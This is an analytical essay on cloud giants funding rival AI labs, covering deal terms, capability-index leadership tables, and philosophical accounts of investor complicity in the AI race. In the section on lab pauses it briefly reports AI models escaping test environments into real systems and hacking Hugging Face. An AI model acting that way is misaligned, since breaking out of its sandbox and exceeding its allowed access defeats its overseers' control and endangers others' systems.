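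Google offered Anthropic more money than Amazon did, but at the same $350 billion valuation, so it did not pay a higher price per share. That was roughly Anthropic's valuation when Microsoft and Nvidia made their pledges in November 2025. Since the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion, and some venture firms were suggesting far higher valuations. If Google and Amazon had been competing on price, they would probably have paid more per share.

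Google's option to buy shares at Anthropic's listing dated from March, so the two companies were in talks before Amazon's announcement. The timing alone isn't enough to show that one offer caused the other.

The low price suggests that Anthropic was competing for chips at least as much as the cloud companies were competing for its shares. Anthropic had recently limited subscribers' use of Claude during busy weekday hours, and Mint reported that it was on track to get nearly a gigawatt of capacity from Amazon's chips by the end of the year. But if the price came from an earlier agreement, it is weaker evidence of who had the stronger position in April.

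Having two suppliers helped Anthropic. Amazon could deliver more capacity in 2026 and Google from 2027. Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider" but later made a larger minimum commitment to Google. Competition between the two companies probably let Anthropic expand faster than either would have allowed alone, although in 2026 some of the capacity it gained would otherwise have gone to other chip users.

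OpenAI also benefited from having a second cloud investor. In February, Amazon promised it up to $50 billion. On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Thompson argued in Stratechery that Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud had been hurting its investment in OpenAI. Many businesses wanted models on the cloud they already used, which had favoured Anthropic.

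If Thompson is right, Microsoft gave up an advantage for Azure to protect the value of its OpenAI shares. Amazon's customers could then choose between OpenAI and Anthropic more easily, so the two had to compete harder for those customers, even though the labs shared investors.

The new agreement also removed one possible reason for OpenAI to hurry. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI owed Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue until a panel confirmed that it had reached artificial general intelligence, so reaching that point sooner would have ended the payments sooner. OpenAI now pays through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress.

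### The defence of backing both

Garman defended Amazon's approach in the interview he and Altman gave to Stratechery. He said that AWS succeeds when its partners succeed, even if they compete with Amazon's own products, and that customers can choose whichever product is best. He called this "growing the pie together". When Thompson asked whether Amazon's neutrality had been deliberate or lucky, Garman replied that it was "a little bit on purpose".

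This is a reasonable account of how Amazon makes money, and customers gain from having both models in one place. Amazon also doesn't appear to use its larger stake in Anthropic to hold OpenAI back. Amazon and OpenAI built a new service for running AI agents, which Altman said OpenAI was offering exclusively with Amazon. When asked whether AWS would offer something similar for other models, Garman said it was focused on OpenAI for now. Anthropic therefore couldn't count on equal treatment from Amazon, even though Amazon owned far more of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

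Garman's argument is a weaker answer to worries about a race, because a growing market means more models, more chips and more money for labs to spend on research. An investor that gains whenever its partners grow has little reason to want any of them to slow down. The argument also works best when AWS can give every partner the computing it wants. Altman said in the same interview that customers were asking for more capacity at any price. During a shortage, AWS has to decide which partner waits, so the labs have a reason to order early.

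## What the record since 2023 shows about the speed of the race

Since 2023 the most capable AI models have improved quickly, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each bought into competing labs. It is hard to tell how much those investments sped up progress, because nobody can rerun those years with each investor limited to one lab. Chips also got faster, researchers found new training methods, and ChatGPT proved that people would pay for a chatbot. Each of these would have pushed labs forward without any shared investor.

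Investors also put money into labs that are already making progress. When Google and Amazon offered Anthropic up to $65 billion in April 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had already more than tripled in a few months. Payments and capabilities would rise together whichever one caused the other, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where a lab or an investor did something that one explanation predicts and another doesn't.

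### How long a leader lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

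Claude 3 Opus is some of the best evidence that funding a rival mattered. It appeared about five months after Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic and a little over a year after Google made its own. But Anthropic had also raised $450 million in a round led by a venture firm, and it is unclear how much of the model's training the two cloud companies paid for.

The 17 changes exaggerate the rivalry between labs, because OpenAI often overtook its own models. OpenAI held first place on Epoch's scores from August 2025 until at least early June 2026, except for about three weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. OpenAI replaced its own leading model four times in that period.

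Some changes in the lead are also too small to trust. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. A later Epoch table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch gives both models a plausible range of about 158 to 170.

Even a real change of leader shows how close the labs are, not how fast they are moving. The top score rose 11.3 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the average since spring 2024. The cloud companies' stakes grew over those two years without an obvious change in the trend. Their largest payments to Anthropic began only in April 2026, and much of the computing that came with them arrives in 2027, so these scores can't show the effect of those payments.

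### How many labs are close to the front

At 16 points a year, a lab five points behind the leader trails by roughly four months. By Epoch's scores, at least five developers were that close in late July 2025, compared with only two in mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Best score, July 2025 | Points behind | Best score, June 2026 | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 147.1 | 0 | 161.3 | 0 |
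| Anthropic | 143.1 | 4.0 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 146.2 | 0.9 | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Alibaba | 145.0 | 2.2 | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| xAI | 147.1 | 0 | 148.9 | 12.4 |

The two labs that pulled ahead are the ones that received the most outside money from the large cloud companies. The money may have helped them pull ahead, or the investors may have picked labs that were already doing well. Google made most of its payments to Anthropic only after Anthropic had become a leader, which supports the second explanation for 2026. Google's early payments, and Amazon's, are harder to explain that way.

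Labs more than five points behind also put pressure on the leaders. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Many are cheap, open models that anyone can download and modify. Vercel is a platform that sends developers' requests to different models. Open models handled more than half of its text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending on Vercel.

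Prices have also fallen sharply. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the cost of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. By then Amazon and Microsoft each had a stake in both companies. If shared ownership were weakening competition between them, large price cuts would be surprising. But cheaper computing explains part of the fall, and Amazon's share of OpenAI was probably too small to change either lab's prices.

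### Where the labs' computing comes from

About half of the computing under Anthropic's largest contracts comes from its own shareholders. Its October prospectus also listed $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, according to Hindustan Times. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for 49 percent of the combined value of these leases, the SpaceX contract and Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three companies. They account for about 30 percent of all the purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of September, a total that includes less certain items. Broadcom helps make Google's chips, so both percentages understate how much Anthropic depends on Google's technology.

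OpenAI's announced contracts show a similar pattern. Microsoft and Amazon account for 56 percent of the combined value of its contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Including smaller suppliers would lower that share. Amazon signed its first computing contract with OpenAI three months before investing in it, so a cloud company could sell computing to the lab without owning shares in it.

These percentages measure the value of contracts with different lengths and terms, not the chips each lab uses today. They still show that suppliers without a large stake in a lab will sell it enormous amounts of computing. The hyperscalers' stakes may have mattered more in 2023, when a young lab with little revenue had less to offer a supplier.

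### Labs that race without a rival's money

Meta builds frontier models without a hyperscaler as a major owner. It can pay for them with advertising revenue. Its Muse Spark model scored 154.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, close to Google's best score. Meta therefore had a reason and the means to compete whether or not Amazon owned part of Anthropic.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, drew level with OpenAI on the index in July 2025. Google then held shares in SpaceX but SpaceX had not yet bought xAI. The case isn't entirely free of hedging, because Nvidia had invested in xAI as well as in its rivals. xAI also fell well behind during the following year, and SpaceX now rents some of its computing to Anthropic. Owning a great deal of computing was evidently not enough to stay at the front.

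Chinese labs are an imperfect comparison because cloud companies fund rival labs in China too. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and in 2024 it disclosed an investment of about $800 million in Moonshot, which makes the competing Kimi models. Google has similarly invested in Anthropic. DeepSeek is a better example of a lab outside such arrangements, since it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and exclusive cloud supplier when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the products that made other companies hurry. A race can therefore happen without cloud companies funding rival labs. These cases don't rule out that such funding sped up the existing race, because Meta and xAI were also responding to Anthropic, which the large cloud companies had funded.

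### Whether one backer could have kept Anthropic at the front

By its October 2026 filing, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the cash it had raised since 2021. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion, which implies it had used roughly $14 billion by the end of 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then. It could have covered the remaining $6 billion or so as well, since two months later it promised OpenAI up to $50 billion.

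OpenAI led the index for a year with GPT-4, and again with o1, while relying on one main backer, Microsoft, for money and computing. Anthropic might have done the same with Amazon in that role, though Amazon would have had much more bargaining power, and venture investors would probably have provided part of the funding anyway.

A single backer probably could not have supplied enough computing for Anthropic by 2026, when the company was already limiting how much subscribers could use Claude. Even two suppliers couldn't remove every limit. Hindustan Times reports that, according to the filing, the chipmaker TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. OpenAI also turned to Oracle and Amazon once it needed more computing than Microsoft supplied.

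Anthropic planned to raise more than $100 billion from public investors in its listing for data centres, staff and training, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026), and it did. That is about half of what Amazon expected to spend on all its capital projects in 2026. Funding from a second hyperscaler therefore probably made little difference to whether Anthropic survived. It probably had more effect on how fast the company grew in 2026, though less after the listing.

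### What investors did when labs paused

The pauses of 2026 offered a chance to see whether investors with stakes in several labs wanted a calmer race or mainly wanted growth. Investors who wanted a calmer race might have welcomed a pause at one lab, since the others could pick up its customers. Those who mainly wanted growth might have objected.

Anthropic delayed the main training of a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Separately, four of its models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused riskier forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also paused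 some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The published accounts describe no hyperscaler asking for these pauses or objecting to them. Google and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares at the November listing, less than a month after the prospectus disclosed the delay, so a short pause didn't deter them. This is weak evidence, though, because stolen weights would have hurt every shareholder. Shareholders might react differently to a long pause over a danger that fell mainly on the public.

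Anthropic warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Its minimum contract commitments to Google and Microsoft also rose by almost $24 billion between September and November.

Raj (2026) reports in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* that OpenAI put off its stock-market listing to 2027, and that Sam Altman said the focus this year was on safety. If press reports about Amazon's conditions are right and the terms haven't changed, the delay may have held up as much as $35 billion from Amazon. OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, including investors' worries about AI spending.

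### Microsoft's answer to the call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly and use the time to strengthen safeguards. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman also agreed and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered the next day. According to NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...': Satya Nadella Joins AI Slowdown Debate*, he supported the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and outside evaluators inside labs, but didn't call for a halt. He also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and said a handful of companies shouldn't control superintelligence. Microsoft would publish a code of conduct for its own MAI models and invite comments.

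Two days later Nadella was more specific on the *All-In* podcast. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reports that he compared an AI agent that hacks a system to a database fault that loses customers' data, where the only choice is to stop and fix it. When the host asked whether frontier development should slow down, he talked instead about broad access and competition. He advised companies to use many models and welcomed open models as a check on closed ones.

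A shareholder who wanted to soften the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to ask for more competition. Nadella's position makes more sense for a company that sells computing and software to everyone and whose own models trail the leaders. Slower progress on the leading models would hurt Microsoft less than slower adoption by its customers. He may also believe what he said. But he spoke about principles for the industry and made no public offer to relax the spending commitments of a lab that paused.

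### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic has supported a slowdown several times while raising money to go faster. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to stop if its safeguards fell short. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such a promise made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) notes that in June, days after raising $65 billion, the company argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development.

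Anthropic keeps the same condition for slowing down in its prospectus, though it will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally. Mowshowitz reads the company's central business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reads Anthropic as claiming in the filing that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) noted that the listing came weeks after Amodei's essay and could help Anthropic expand faster.

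Anthropic admitted that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". This is good evidence that rivals affect Anthropic's pace, but poor evidence about the effect of hyperscaler funding, since Anthropic would face the same problem if Meta, xAI and OpenAI had no hyperscaler money.

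### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nadella and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it but did not sign.

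The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that it has no penalties or timeline. It also sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it won't slow the race. In his model, even requiring every lab to put a quarter of its computing into safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent.

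It is hard to conclude much from Amazon and Microsoft not signing. They could have seen the accord as a matter for leading labs, but Nvidia signed even though it mainly sells chips, and Amazon and Microsoft both develop and deploy models. Google presumably signed as the maker of Gemini, since none of the four requirements concerns a company's stakes in other labs or the terms on which it sells them computing.

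Investors also have a legal reason to stay quiet about pace. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from cooperating on safety, and that an agreement to pause could look like competitors restricting output. A shareholder that asked two rival labs to slow down together might attract the same suspicion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already meet the labs in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, where they could raise the subject. Clearer legal guidance would make it easier to tell whether antitrust risk explains their silence.

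### What data could separate the explanations

Most of these observations fit more than one of the forces described earlier.

| Observation | Mechanism it supports | Other likely explanation | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead | Funding another lab adds a serious rival | Anthropic would have found other money | Cost, dates and funding of its training |
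| OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead by June 2026 | Outside money and chips keep a lab at the front | Investors chose labs that were already succeeding | Payment and chip delivery dates beside training dates |
| Labs with a shared investor kept cutting prices | Supplying several labs rewards growth more than shared ownership rewards restraint | Computing became cheaper, and outside rivals cut prices | Profit per model before and after each investment |
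| Commitments grew while labs called for a slowdown | Contracts reward growth | Customers wanted more than the labs could supply | The hidden contract terms, and how labs used chips during a pause |
| Meta and xAI competed without a hyperscaler's backing | The prize alone is enough for a race | Both were reacting to labs that hyperscalers had funded | Their internal plans before and after rivals' releases |

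Google could provide the most useful test, because it owns part of Anthropic but no part of OpenAI. If the stake makes Google compete less hard with Anthropic, DeepMind should respond less to a new Claude model than to an equally strong GPT model. Researchers could check this using records of how DeepMind moved chips and staff after each release, if they also accounted for how much business Google stood to lose each time. If DeepMind responded equally to both, the stake probably isn't weakening competition between Google and Anthropic.

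A second test needs a cloud company's records of who got scarce chips. Google's records could show whether Anthropic's orders led Google to build more capacity or only diverted chips from DeepMind and smaller customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have such records but little reason to publish them.

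## Whether the investor answers for the race as a whole

An investor in an AI lab could be responsible for how the lab behaves, for how much the investment speeds it up, and for the race between that lab and its rivals. If Google's money helped Anthropic train a model early, Google may be responsible for that model's release date. It would take a separate argument to show that Google is also responsible for DeepMind and OpenAI hurrying to catch up.

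The claims about conduct and speed apply to any large backer, including Spark Capital, which led Anthropic's 2023 round. Only the claim about the race as a whole depends on the investor funding several competitors. It is also the hardest to prove, because nobody planned the race and each company can blame the others.

Responsibility can mean blame for the past or a duty to act now. An investor that bought its shares in good faith may deserve no blame but still have a duty to help if it is well placed to do so.

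### The argument from funding the rival

1. Developing frontier AI faster than safety work can keep up puts outsiders at risk, so a company that does it needs a good reason.
2. The usual reason is that a rival will otherwise win, perhaps a less careful one.
3. That reason works as an excuse only if the company did not help to make the rival strong.
4. An investor that pays two labs and sells them chips has helped each to become the threat that the other cites.
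5. The investor therefore can't excuse the pace of either lab by pointing to the other.
6. So it must justify funding the rivalry as a whole, or use its influence to make the rivalry less dangerous.

The argument applies to the investor and doesn't undermine a lab's own excuse that its rivals force it to hurry. Anthropic has never funded OpenAI, so it can still cite OpenAI as a reason to hurry. DeepMind's excuse is weaker because Google owns it. If DeepMind has to move faster because Claude leads in coding, Google's money and chips are part of the reason Claude leads.

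Someone who thinks the race is harmless will reject the first step. The fifth can also be disputed, because a company can help create a danger that it later has to take as given. Google can't take Claude off the market. If slowing DeepMind would only give Anthropic the lead, that is true no matter who funded Anthropic.

So the fifth step holds in a narrower form. Google may take Anthropic's strength into account when it decides how fast DeepMind should go, but it can't claim that it had no part in the rivalry. The step applies more strongly to choices an investor has yet to make. Amazon already owned a large part of Anthropic when it agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It could not treat OpenAI's future strength as something outside its influence, because it was deciding how much to add to that strength.

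### Small stakes, silent stakes and willing substitutes

The fourth step fails for Microsoft's €15 million stake in Mistral, which did little to make Mistral a threat to anyone. It also fails for Google's indirect interest in Grok, because Google bought its SpaceX shares in 2015, eight years before xAI existed.

But a contribution can be large even when its percentage share is small. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) rejects the idea that people who act together each answer for a share of the result. In one of his cases, four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Any of them could leave and save fifty other people instead. If each gets credit for a quarter of the lives saved, or 25, leaving looks better, but it would let a hundred people die to save fifty. Parfit concluded that each should count the whole hundred. If a fifth person is available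 for the platform, one of the five adds nothing by staying and should go and save others.

By this reasoning, Google's 13.4 percent stake does not measure how much of Anthropic's progress Google is responsible for. The $300 million it invested in 2022 may have contributed a great deal to that progress, and its last $10 billion almost nothing.

Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are enormous. An investment that raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million would cause about 8,000 deaths on average. An investor therefore can't dismiss an investment just because it will probably change nothing. But a small investment might equally lower the chance, and nobody can tell which when the stake is as small as Microsoft's in Mistral.

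An investor without votes has less control over a lab, but the chips it supplies still speed up the lab's research. *The ethics of shareholding* (2002) argues that it is generally wrong to buy shares in a company that is behaving badly unless the buyer is able and willing to stop it, with others if necessary. The argument depends on shareholders authorising the chief executive's conduct through the board. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so Google doesn't authorise Anthropic's conduct as an ordinary shareholder would. But without votes, Google also can't stop bad conduct, so if Anthropic were behaving badly, Google would not meet the paper's condition for buying its shares.

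Investors can also say that someone else would have paid. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) examines the same defence for shoppers. Katz imagines a chain store that sells dresses made by enslaved children and would stop only if fewer than 10,000 people bought them. With a million buyers, one more purchase changes nothing. Katz argues that the buyer still contributes, just as each of four people who vote for a measure helps to pass it when it needs only three votes. No single vote was necessary, but each belonged to a group of three that would have been enough.

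Anthropic's early funding resembles the vote. Amazon could probably have covered what Anthropic spent up to 2025, so Google's money may not have been necessary, but it still helped keep the lab going. Katz accepts that some contributions are too small to give much reason to avoid making them. Google's purchase at the listing was probably one of these, since other buyers wanted the shares.

Chips are much harder to replace than money, because few companies could have supplied computing on the scale that Google and Amazon did in 2026. The defence that someone else would have paid is therefore weakest for the computing, the part of the deals that did most to speed up Anthropic.

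### Parfit on what people do together

Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. For example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made things worse, yet both plainly acted wrongly.

On this principle, Google can't excuse its early investment in Anthropic by saying that Amazon would have kept the lab at the front, and Amazon can't use Google as an excuse either. Even without the principle, Microsoft could hardly make this excuse for its early backing of OpenAI, because OpenAI had no comparable backer at the time.

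It is harder to say who belongs to the set that caused the race. Parfit defined such a set as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. He specified the smallest group to exclude bystanders. Otherwise, he noted, the dancer Fred Astaire would count as one of a murder victim's killers, since the victim would also have lived if the actual killers and Astaire had all acted differently.

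If only OpenAI and Anthropic were racing, either could have ended the contest by refusing to hurry. The smallest group that could have ended it would be a single lab, and the investors would escape responsibility. With DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs also racing, no one lab could end it, and several different groups might qualify as the smallest. Parfit noticed the same difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform but only four are needed. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that he assumed an easy, practical way to assign responsibility for single acts from the total effects of a set, and the race is a good example of her point.

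Parfit himself gave up the principle. In his rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects", and asked instead what each person had reason to believe when acting. Two gunmen who don't know about each other are both to blame because each tried to kill. If they agreed to shoot, each is to blame because his agreement made the other's shot more likely. If they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot, the blame depends on their motives.

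On this later view, the answer depends on the investor and the date. Microsoft in 2019, Google in late 2022 and Amazon in September 2023 could expect their money to matter, because the labs they backed had few alternatives. By the November 2026 listing, Google could expect other buyers to replace it. Amazon's deal with OpenAI falls in between, because OpenAI could raise money elsewhere but also needed computing. Nothing public suggests that the three companies agreed with one another to fund rival labs.

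Under the later view, it also matters whether an investor should have expected good or harm. If Google had good evidence that a careful second lab would make AI safer, it acted rightly by this test, even if its money ended up intensifying the race.

### Kutz on taking part in a shared aim

The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases responsibility mainly on what people intend. In *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, Kutz (2010) writes, "Participation means implication". *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) explains his view that people answer for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference" they make. If one friend brings wine to a picnic and another brings cheese, each can say "we had a picnic". Kutz therefore rejects two excuses that an investor without votes might give, that it made no difference and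 that it had no control.

Google and Amazon intend for Anthropic to build and sell leading models, and they supply chips and data centres for that purpose. Under Kutz's principle, they share responsibility for harm that Anthropic does in pursuing this aim. By the same principle, Microsoft shares responsibility for such harm by OpenAI and, to a lesser degree, by Anthropic.

The labs do not share an aim of racing. Each wants to win and would probably be glad if the others stopped, so there is no joint project for an investor to join. Kutz's principle therefore gives a firm verdict on an investor's part in each lab but almost none on its part in the race. Amazon comes closest to an exception, since Matt Garman described its partners' success as its own, but the aim they share is to sell more, and their haste is a side effect.

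Kutz expected people to describe their own part too narrowly. One of his examples is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university lab gets money from the US Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz thinks her work makes sense only as part of the funder's project. A cloud company that says it only rents out computers may also be describing its part too narrowly.

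Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves without any strain. She asks instead whether a person's account of their role is coherent given the rules of the institution they work in. By that test, Amazon can't easily call itself a neutral landlord, since it releases investment money when Anthropic adds computing capacity. Pauer-Studer developed the test for individuals in professional roles, so it applies to a company only by analogy.

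Lawson (2013) loosens Kutz's principle so that knowing participation in a collective harm is enough for blame. All three hyperscalers would probably meet this standard, because the labs they fund have publicly warned that the race is dangerous. But it might also cover Nvidia, a pension fund with AI shares and a business that pays for Claude, and so treat them much the same as the companies that back several labs.

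### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity

Grading investors' contributions would help distinguish a hyperscaler from a pension fund. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are joint wrongdoers, each fully responsible for it. According to Katz's account of the book, an accomplice must act voluntarily and must know, or be in a position to know, that the act will help someone do wrong.

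If racing is wrong, Google does wrong itself by racing through DeepMind, and it also contributes to Anthropic's wrong by funding it. Amazon and Microsoft race too, through their Nova and MAI models, but those models have put less pressure on the leading labs.

*What is complicity?* writes out Lepora and Goodin's measure of an accomplice's blame as

(responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

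Responsibility depends on whether the accomplice acted freely and could have known about the wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. An accomplice who shares the wrongdoer's purpose deserves some blame even if the help achieved nothing. But if the main act isn't wrong, there is nothing to be complicit in. Someone who sees the labs' competition as ordinary business will therefore not find the investors complicit.

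The size of the contribution depends on several things. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, mentions how essential, central, proximate and irreversible the help was. Lepora and Goodin also mention how frequent it was. The table uses some of these measures and adds shared purpose.

| Measure | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could its help have been decisive? | Perhaps, for Anthropic in 2022 and 2023 | Perhaps, for Anthropic from 2023; unlikely for OpenAI | Very likely, for OpenAI from 2019 to 2023 |
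| How close is it to the racing? | Runs DeepMind and supplies Anthropic | Supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI | Supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI |
| How long is it bound to Anthropic? | Until July 2033 | Until April 2036 | Until mid-2033 |
| Does it want one lab to win? | Yes, DeepMind | Only weakly | Somewhat, through its large OpenAI stake |

Microsoft seems to have contributed most to the race in the past, since it did most to put OpenAI at the front. Google plays a larger part now because it competes directly. Amazon shares the aim of winning less than the other two do, but it began funding OpenAI when the rivalry with Anthropic was already obvious, so it can't claim it didn't know. These are judgements of degree, and Lepora and Goodin's formula does not make them precise.

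Lawford-Smith, who writes about shoppers and labour injustice, also prefers their account to Kutz's. She then asks whether complicity in an injustice creates as strong a responsibility as benefiting from it does. The question applies to hyperscalers, since Google's Anthropic shares were worth about $114 billion more at the listing than Google had paid for them.

### Young's four measures

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame was poorly suited to harm that arises when many people follow accepted rules. Her best-known example was clothing from sweatshops, where no single shopper, brand or factory owner sets the conditions. In her view, everyone whose actions help sustain such a system shares a duty to change it together. She thought that how much a person or company should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and ability to act collectively.

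All three hyperscalers have a great deal of power over the race because they set the terms on which labs get chips, though they can't choose the labs' research. Young advised people to work where they have the most influence. The hyperscalers also have privilege, meaning that they benefit from the system. Their interests conflict, because they profit from growth but a catastrophe would ruin them. They are unusually able to act collectively, because they already meet the labs in the Frontier Model Forum.

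Young's approach leads to the strongest conclusion about the race itself, and it makes investing in rival labs matter in a way the other theories don't. An investor in one lab can offer better terms only to that lab, whereas Amazon can offer the same terms to OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. On Young's view, this extra power means Amazon should do more.

Young was writing about injustice, in which a system leaves some groups dominated or deprived while others benefit. The race fits this description less well because a catastrophe would also hurt the companies that profit, though people who had no say would bear most of the risk. Martha Nussbaum raised a different objection in her foreword to Young's last book. She argued that if a company has a duty to help change a system and does nothing for years, blame becomes appropriate after all.

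### The case for funding rivals

A defender of the hyperscalers could accept all these theories and still say that funding rivals did more good than harm. The most serious defence is that it helped keep one company from gaining too much power. If OpenAI had kept its early lead until AI could speed up AI research, other labs might never have caught up, and one company could have set prices and resisted governments. A second lab of similar strength gives customers, employees and officials an alternative. When Anthropic switched off its two newest models in June 2026, its customers could turn to other labs.

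Critics can reply that DeepMind, Meta or xAI would have prevented dominance without Anthropic. That objection only partly succeeds, because Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead, and the other labs' later success is clearer with hindsight. A better objection is that preventing dominance requires a strong second lab, but not payments that depend on growth. Google and Amazon could have kept Anthropic competitive without tying money to revenue or computing capacity. This objection succeeds, so the defence justifies the early stakes much better than the 2026 terms.

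The second defence is that a safety-minded lab has to be at the frontier to do any good, because it needs the most capable models to study their dangers and because rivals pay more attention to a leader. In September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access, and a lab far behind would have had less influence. Funding Anthropic may therefore have improved safety at OpenAI.

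Anthropic's record weakens this defence but does not defeat it. Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards fell short, and in Gan's model, restraint by one of three labs achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. The strongest objection is that Anthropic's caution is a reason to fund Anthropic and not its rivals, yet Amazon has promised more money to OpenAI than to Anthropic, and Microsoft owns far more of OpenAI than of Anthropic. The defence therefore fails for both companies. Google has a better case, because it already owned DeepMind and could reasonably prefer a careful competitor to a careless one.

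An investor could avoid the objection by funding any lab that met a safety standard, but none of the known conditions on the hyperscalers' payments requires a lab to meet one.

The third defence is that an investor with shares in every lab doesn't care which one wins, so it has less reason than a backer of a single lab to demand that a lab cut corners to beat the others. The theory of common ownership supports part of this, but the cloud companies' stakes are unequal and mostly carry no control. An investor that doesn't care who wins can still want every lab to grow faster, as a seller of computing usually does, so neutrality alone is not enough to slow the race. However, a neutral investor loses less than a single-lab backer from a rule that binds every lab, so it is reasonable to expect such an investor to support one.

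### Universal ownership

James Hawley and Andrew Williams helped to develop the idea of the universal owner around 2000. A universal owner is a pension fund or other institution that holds small parts of most large companies. Such a fund bears the costs that one of its companies imposes on another. If a factory pollutes a river and ruins a fishery downstream, a fund that holds shares in both loses on the fishery some of what it gains on the factory, so it has a financial reason to want less pollution.

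Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, uses this reasoning to explain why large investors have pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions. Condon argues that a group of minority shareholders may sometimes steer a firm away from maximising its own profit. Common owners who soften competition usually gain at customers' expense, whereas a universal owner can gain by preventing harm.

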